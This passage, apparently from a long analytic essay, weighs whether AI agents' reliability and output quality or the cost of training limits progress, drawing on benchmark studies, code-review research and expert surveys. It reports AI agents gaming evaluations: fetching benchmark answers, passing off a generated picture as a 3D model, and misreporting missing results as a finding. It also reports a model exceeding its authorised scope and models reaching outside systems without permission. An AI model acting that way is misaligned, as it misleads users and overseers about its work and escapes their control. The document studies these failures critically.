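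Outcome consistency remained low, with scores between 0.55 and 0.87. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their running costs varied a lot. They handled broken tools well, and eight of the 15 agents lost no accuracy. But they lost between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when the instructions were reworded.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its attempts vary more. This is a problem for the claim that training cost is the limit, because the money buys larger models. However, the four most accurate agents on the dashboard also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. Larger models may therefore be less consistent mainly in their actions and running costs, which matters less to a user who gets the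 right result every time.

### How small the gains were

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%.

That comparison makes the improvement look smaller than it is. Robustness makes up a third of the average, and all the agents already score at least 0.84 on it, so that third has little room to rise. The best agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest reliability scores, which fits the view that reliability comes with capability. But among those six, reliability barely rises with accuracy. An agent that solves 66.5% of tasks scores 0.84 on reliability,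 and the one that solves 80.0% scores 0.85.

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's researchers also found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers, and that some went straight to copies of the answers online. They closed these loopholes before the final version.

The study's two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. It also used only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different one might change the results. Turning off random word choice may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The study doesn't cover models released after mid-2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

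### Would enough accuracy make agents reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that enough capability would make agents reliable by arguing that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Below that level, they argue in an appendix, developers can find the cause if an agent always fails on the same tasks, but not if the failures change from run to run. An accurate agent may also do much worse when someone rephrases a request.

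The objection is stronger than this reply allows, at least for consistency. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)^2. The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so a highly accurate agent must be consistent even if it isn't perfect. The reply holds up better for discrimination, because an agent that fails on 1% of tasks may give no hint which ones. Much then depends on how quickly success rates approach 100% on the long tasks that make up skilled work.

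### Task length at two success rates

METR, a nonprofit research institute that tests AI systems, measures this with the *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the human time at which it is 80%. Both horizons describe a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the AI spends on it.

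| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | 3 h 06 min | 0.19 or less |

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. The first four models took METR's original tests, and Mythos took a later version with more tasks. The two versions are reasonably comparable, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with the new tasks, the results generally fell within the old margins of error. Mythos has only a minimum for its 50% horizon because, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

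METR published all of these figures between March 2025 and May 2026. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos, the 50% horizon grew at least 16-fold and the 80% horizon about 12-fold. Mythos's 80% horizon is longer than GPT-5's 50% horizon. This favours the cost claim, since reliability rose along with capability, without developers needing a separate method to produce it. The evidence is indirect, however, because better training methods also contributed to the rise. A large gap also remains between the two horizons, since a user who needs Mythos to succeed 80% of the time has to give it tasks no more than about a fifth as long as those it completes half the time.

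A 50% horizon is also an average over tasks of that length, and success rates can vary widely between them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, it would solve about 66% of all the tasks at least once in six attempts and 34% every time. Paying for more attempts would not help with the third it never solves.

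### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the gap between the horizons. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. This is the compounding formula from LeCun's argument, with minutes as the steps. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length *t* is:

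success = 0.5^(t ÷ H)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. The horizon for any other success rate *s* is then:

horizon = H × ln(s) ÷ ln(0.5)

This gives an 80% horizon of 0.32 × H and a 99% horizon of 0.0145 × H, or about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

The measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are all below 0.32, the value a constant failure rate would produce, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is less than a third of that. If its failure rate were constant, both horizons would imply the same 99% horizon. Its 50% horizon implies about four minutes and its 80% horizon little more than one, so the failure rate can't be constant.

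In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, it has one extra number, *k*:

success = 0.5^((t ÷ H)^k)

When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. For AI agents, *k* was about 0.6. That value makes the 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which fits the recent models better. But it also makes the 99% horizon about 1,160 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds.

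METR's own curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, or around 17 minutes in this example. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". A user who needs 99% success can't tell from the data whether to give the agent one-minute tasks or 15-minute ones.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible to pass, no agent could reach 99%. Given how many errors τ-bench contained, this is a serious practical problem.

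### What changes as models improve

The value of *k* hardly changed as models improved. Better models failed less at every stage, but their failure rate still fell in the same way during the task. People have a lower *k*, about 0.37, so their failure rate falls faster. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks (Ord's first essay gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives).

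One explanation is that people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, and that larger training runs haven't given AI agents the same skill. That would support the methods claim. But Ord points out that the human data combine people of different abilities. A mixed group's success rate declines slowly on long tasks because the strongest people keep succeeding, even if nobody is better at recovering from mistakes. Mixing easy and hard tasks could also lower *k* for AI agents, so these numbers are weak evidence about how people or AI agents behave during a task.

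The cost claim could be true even if *k* never changes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does with a constant failure rate, or about ten with *k* at 0.6. That delay is three and a half to six years at seven months per doubling, or two to three and a half years at four months. Reliability would then need no special method, but the trend would have to continue for several more years.

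### How firm the horizons are

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

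The ratios in the table are also less certain than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small change in ability can move a horizon a long way within that range. Four of the five 80% horizons in the table fall there, which may help explain why Claude Opus 4.5's is so short. It also means that the rise from 27 minutes to more than three hours took a larger gain in ability than the same multiplication would have taken between 2 and 30 minutes.

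### Longer tasks and tasks without a checker

As agents improve, METR needs longer tasks, which are expensive to prepare and repeat. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five difficult tasks (METR, 2026), too few to show whether an agent would succeed 99% of the time on similar work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models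 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the view that the limit is the lack of a verifier.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR had given Mythos a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

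OpenAI's figures also give a rough check on Ord's formulas. With a constant failure rate, tasks twice as long should have had a success rate of about 0.46^2, or 21%, in October. The actual rate was 35%, so the failure rate seems to have fallen during the task here too. But the comparison may be misleading, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may pick long ones that suit the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

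## The quality of AI output in real work

Researchers usually have a program score an agent's work, because this is cheap and gives the same score every time. In ordinary work, a person decides whether to use the result and may object to things the program didn't check.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. A program then runs two sets of tests, one to check whether the problem is fixed and the other to check whether everything else still works.

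Code that passes these tests is often not good enough to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to shared code. They decided whether they would merge each one without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written PRs that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 24% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 35%.

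Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had a single attempt, without the feedback a human contributor normally gets. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. Quality also seems to have improved from one Claude model to the next. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many changes that had failed the tests began to pass them but were still badly written, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved the code quality. So the study is good evidence that test scores overstate how useful a model is, but weak evidence that closing the gap needs a new method.

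### Twice as many changes at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked the company's engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged each month within a year. The company put no limits on their use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

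A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Developers didn't have to reverse or repair a larger share of changes than before, even though the average change had grown. This counts against the claim that a lack of methods for quality is the limit, at least for ordinary commercial software, because output doubled and the usual signs of bad code didn't become more common.

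However, doubling the number of changes at the same reversal rate doubles the number of reversals, and the rate includes only faults that somebody noticed. People also had less chance to notice faults. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated tools soon reviewed more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

The company is also an unusually favourable case. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because its developers chose when to start using AI. Output barely rose in its older code.

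Open-source projects show a similar lack of scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that other people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes only about 8 percentage points less often than other changes, and that the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those with no trace of AI. People seem to be checking all kinds of code less, not only trusting AI more.

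Automated review may not make up for this. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined code changes that bots wrote and GitHub's Copilot reviewed. At any given time, these changes were about a fifth less likely to be merged than those in the comparison group. This suggests that maintainers don't treat an AI review as sufficient, though it doesn't prove that the code was worse.

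### From written code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens to the extra code, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The study matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own to 180%.

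Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They explain the pattern by human bottlenecks, and estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard formula that economists use shows how much this matters. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, then:

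output = (½ × AI^(−3) + ½ × human^(−3))^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, raising the AI input by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by only 24%. Even an infinite amount of AI would raise it by 26%. This assumes equal weights, but the result is close to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues measured.

If this is roughly right, making AI coding cheaper does little until something speeds up or replaces the human part of the work. Some of that work is checking, which a better verifier could take over. The rest includes deciding what to build and finding people who want it. Total app use may also be flat because people have limited time. The study therefore shows that the cost of writing code isn't the main limit on finished software, but it can't show that poor quality is.

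### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) tests AI on paid work outside coding as well, using 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

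When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best success rate has risen sixfold in less than a year, though Fable 5 still fails on about five projects in six.

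Larger training runs may explain part of the rise, but the testers also changed how they ran the agents. Each agent got better software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget per project has risen from $30 to $50 for most models and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

Unreliable work adds to cost. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every attempt, each acceptable result would cost about $950 in computing, because most attempts fail, while clients paid professionals an average of $633. The actual computing cost is lower because many projects don't use the whole budget, but somebody also has to inspect the failures.

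AI agents' success on these projects doesn't fall as the projects take people longer, so a client can't use METR's time horizons to decide which freelance jobs to give an agent. An agent may finish in minutes illustration work that would take a person hours, but still be unable to transcribe a piece of music.

In the first round, 45.6% of failed projects were of amateur quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt files (a project could have several faults). A simple program can detect a missing or corrupt file, and developers can train models to avoid these faults, but a program that recognises amateur work is much harder to write.

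Even a very high score on the index wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, also point out that projects like those in the index come with clear instructions and need little outside context.

### Research that has no scoring rule

Epoch AI tested the newest models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet, but that they would still have rejected or revised everything the models produced. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

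Epoch had already dropped one task from the evaluation, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as models improve. If the cost of training is the limit, we would expect this pattern, with AI becoming good enough at one task after another as its capability rises. The tasks that remain mostly depend on judgement.

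Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder task. They took the main questions from two unpublished submissions to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to write a paper on each. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and more money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

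The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

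Both agents had spent less than half of their budget when they finished, so running costs were not what stopped them. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments. A verifier that identifies bad drafts helps only if the system can work out what to do about them, and a more capable model might be able to.

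Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues contrast this failure with several projects in which agents beat skilled people at AI research with a fixed score, such as training a small language model faster. In those projects, the agents could try many changes and keep whatever raised the score.

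### Where checking is cheap

Mathematics is the clearest case of a field where results can be checked strictly and with little effort. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

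The same model wrote both groups, so the training budget doesn't explain why readers can trust one more than the other. A mathematician can accept a Lean proof without knowing how the model found it or how often the model is wrong. Without a Lean proof, somebody has to read the argument line by line, and for hundreds of manuscripts that may take far longer than writing them did. Even with a Lean proof, a person has to check whether the formal statement matches the theorem people care about and judge whether the theorem is interesting, because the computer can't do either.

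Software tests are a weaker kind of verifier because they check only some of the possible inputs. METR's maintainers rejected code that had passed the tests, but tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found this second flaw in at least 59.4% of them. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems had flaws of any kind.

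A developer whose model scores 80% on such a test can't easily tell how much of the remaining 20% is the model's fault. Larger training runs can't properly fix these failures, and a model that learns to pass a faulty test has learned something useless. The audit also suggests that METR's adjusted gap may be slightly too large, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In its own small check, that assumption was wrong for one problem in 27.

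AI judges have had similar trouble with freelance work. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. Its testers adjusted it on older models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%, respectively.

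One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around it to catch this, something today's agents do badly. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for measuring progress, but a client couldn't rely on it to decide whether to pay.

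### Methods that might supply quality

Reinforcement learning is only as good as its verifier. If a developer rewarded GPT-5.5 whenever the freelance judge accepted its work, at least 65% of the rewards would at first go to projects that human evaluators would reject. The judge accepted 17.9% of all projects, while human evaluators would accept at most 6.25%.

*Formal verification* is a stricter method. An engineer writes down exactly what a program must do, and a proof shows that the program does it for every possible input. AI makes this more attractive, because a model can do the laborious work of writing the proof and a proof checker can catch its mistakes. But someone must first write an exact specification. One brief in the Remote Labor Index is for an animated advertisement that builds trust in a tree-care company, and nobody knows how to express that as a condition a computer could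 prove. The same is true of a general instruction to an agent, such as not doing more than the user would want.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It doesn't need a complete specification, and independent reviewers can look for gaps in it. Engineers already use safety cases for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. For AI, the argument might combine test results, limits on what the system can access, and a plan for people to step in.

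Tests are poor evidence about rare failures. If a system fails once in a thousand tasks, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent tasks without failing, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and about three million for one in a million. The test tasks also have to resemble the real ones. That is feasible for a system with a narrow job, but nobody can list in advance all the tasks people will give a general-purpose agent. A developer with a larger budget can run more trials, but still can't be sure that they resemble the agent's real tasks.

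### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, having already paid to train the model, it announced that it was shelving the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it described its work to users. In some tests, it went beyond its task without checking first, or didn't accurately report what it had done.

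Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone than its predecessor to "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying will probably finish more tasks, which raises its average score, but it also has more opportunities to act without authorisation. This supports the claim that the limit is a lack of methods for quality more directly than most of the evidence from the field, because the model got better at finishing work while one part of its reliability apparently got worse.

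OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Over the summer, it and Anthropic had disclosed security incidents in which models under test gained access to outside systems without permission. In late September, OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. During the pause, those training runs were not held back by a shortage of money or chips.

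OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI says the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. If the company also fixed the model's tendency to exceed its instructions in those seven weeks, then ordinary development work was enough, and the strong version of the claim that methods are the limit looks too pessimistic. But OpenAI sets its own bar for release, and Bloomberg's report has no figures on how often GPT-6.2 exceeds its instructions.

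Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, the only known change. This limits the harm the models can do without making them more dependable. It is a sensible precaution during training, but a customer who wants an agent to book flights or update a website has to let it go online.

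## What researchers say the limit is

Two surveys since 2025 have asked more directly than most what is holding up general AI, and in both, more people doubted that present methods were enough than thought they were. Most surveys of AI researchers ask when general AI will arrive. Those answers don't identify the obstacle, because a person who says 2050 may be waiting for cheaper chips or for a new idea.

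### Surveys about the obstacle

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, and 475 people took part. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia, a fifth worked in corporate research, and a fifth were students.

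TechSpot, like much of the press, describes the result as the opinion of 76% of 475 researchers, but participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, and *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, puts the figure for hype at 36%. If a similar share answered the questions about general AI, the result is the opinion of 76% of roughly 170 to 260 people who chose that topic.

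It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old when AAAI was preparing its report. A respondent who saw reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a new approach could have answered "unlikely" and still expected the progress that followed.

AAAI's other questions are closer to the issue of quality. Around 60% of respondents disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved, and 77% thought research on new network designs was important for trustworthiness. 61.8% thought that reaching human-level reasoning would take at least half *symbolic* techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. Asked about the biggest challenge in evaluating AI systems, 40% chose a lack of suitable methods and 18% chose cost or time. This was the only question in which AAAI compared methods and cost directly, and it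 covered only evaluation.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% said general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. Even if the sample was random, the 52.4% figure could be off by about ten percentage points, so the survey can't show that most researchers think a breakthrough is needed.

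People who think a method is missing don't necessarily expect a long wait for general AI. Of the same respondents, 22.3% said general AI already exists, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Together that is 66%, so at least 18% of respondents must have said both that a breakthrough is needed and that general AI is here or less than five years away.

### Surveys about the date

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the models in this debate existed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. The respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, whereas the 2016 survey put the same chance at 2061.

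AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks, and high-level machine intelligence is defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The gap is also about three times as large as the shift over eight years of surveys. AI Impacts says the reason for the gap isn't clear.

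*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another possible bias, that forecasters tend to put general AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The evidence for this is limited. Estimates from AI Impacts' respondents fit the pattern in 2023 (24 years) and 2024 (18 years), but not in 2016 (45 years). Their latest date is similar to the one in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reported an even chance by 2040 to 2050.

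The most recent large set of answers comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests.

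The 2050 date is less firm than it sounds, because an 80% chance of agreement this century, half of it by 2050, means only about a 40% chance by then. Respondents were also predicting what other panellists would agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting the event. The Forecasting Research Institute had to reword a published result from an earlier round because of a similar confusion. In the 2026 round, the institute asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is much closer to the dispute between cost and methods, but its highlights don't include the answers.

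### Arguments for computing

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the standard statement of the case for computing in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers had built their own knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. General methods based on search or learning then overtook those programs, because the general methods kept improving as computing became cheaper.

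In "The Bitter Lesson," Rich Sutton advises researchers to work on methods that can make use of more computing. People often cite the essay to support the claim that cost is the limit, but his argument is narrower, because somebody still has to find those methods. A larger budget would have done little for a chess program that relied on hand-written advice from grandmasters.

The heads of the leading laboratories have argued mostly from trends. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that, if you "eyeball the rate" of improvement, it looks as though we'll reach general AI by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI bases similar confidence on "what we see today". Neither man explains in these quotations how the remaining faults will disappear.

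By late 2026, the laboratories were arguing that their models were doing much of the research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects their figures. Anthropic estimates that AI is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of its research and development work, and reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. If agents like these can discover the missing methods, then money spent on running them also buys methods, and the claim that cost is the limit becomes largely the same as the claim that methods are.

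However, these figures measure how much work the agents do, not how many of the important ideas came from agents or how much of their work the researchers threw away. OpenAI's agents still failed at many of the company's own research tasks. The companies produced the figures themselves, and outsiders can't easily check them.

### Arguments for missing methods

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the race for larger models. In an interview in late 2025, he considered whether making them another hundred times larger would transform everything, and said, "I don't think that's true." His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He concluded that the field was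 returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers than before.

This would explain why a model can pass a coding test and still write changes that maintainers reject. If so, training on more tests would widen the gap.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, holds a milder version of this view. Fortune (2026) quotes him in January saying that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". He listed learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. His definition of AGI is stricter than most because it includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, so he could accept that existing methods are enough for much ordinary professional work.

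In 2025, Sutton himself criticized language models for learning to imitate what people write, without goals of their own and without finding out from the world whether they were right. He would prefer systems that learn continually from the results of their actions. I think this follows from the essay, though some readers took it as a reversal. Human writing is another form of human knowledge, and in his view a method that depends on it will lose to one that doesn't. He therefore supports a version of both claims, because he thinks computing will decide the outcome in the long run, but only once developers use it on a better method. Developers could reply that reinforcement learning already gives models feedback on their results, at least where there is a verifier.

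Two other well-known critics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, want systems built differently. Besides his argument about compounding errors, LeCun says text contains too little information about the physical world, and he wants systems that learn to predict how that world behaves. Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, which is close to what most of AAAI's respondents thought human-level reasoning would need.

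Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work on self-driving at Tesla, said in October 2025 that general AI was about a decade away. He said that at Tesla each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about the same amount of work. If the error rate fell with training compute under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, three more nines would need a million times the compute, whereas on Karpathy's account they need about three times the work of one. This suggests that reliability depends on patient engineering rather than a huge budget or a single breakthrough. But driving is a single job, so Tesla's engineers could collect its rare failures and work through them, which is much harder for a general-purpose agent.

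In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes both methods and computing power as possible limits. He thinks AI is in a sense already smart enough for most knowledge work, but confused, poor at acting on its own and prone to invent facts. He gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. He says it could take longer if models need continual learning and memory that current workarounds can't provide, or if a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 slows progress. The shortage would cause more delay if finding better algorithms depends more on computing power than he expects.

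### Who benefits from each answer

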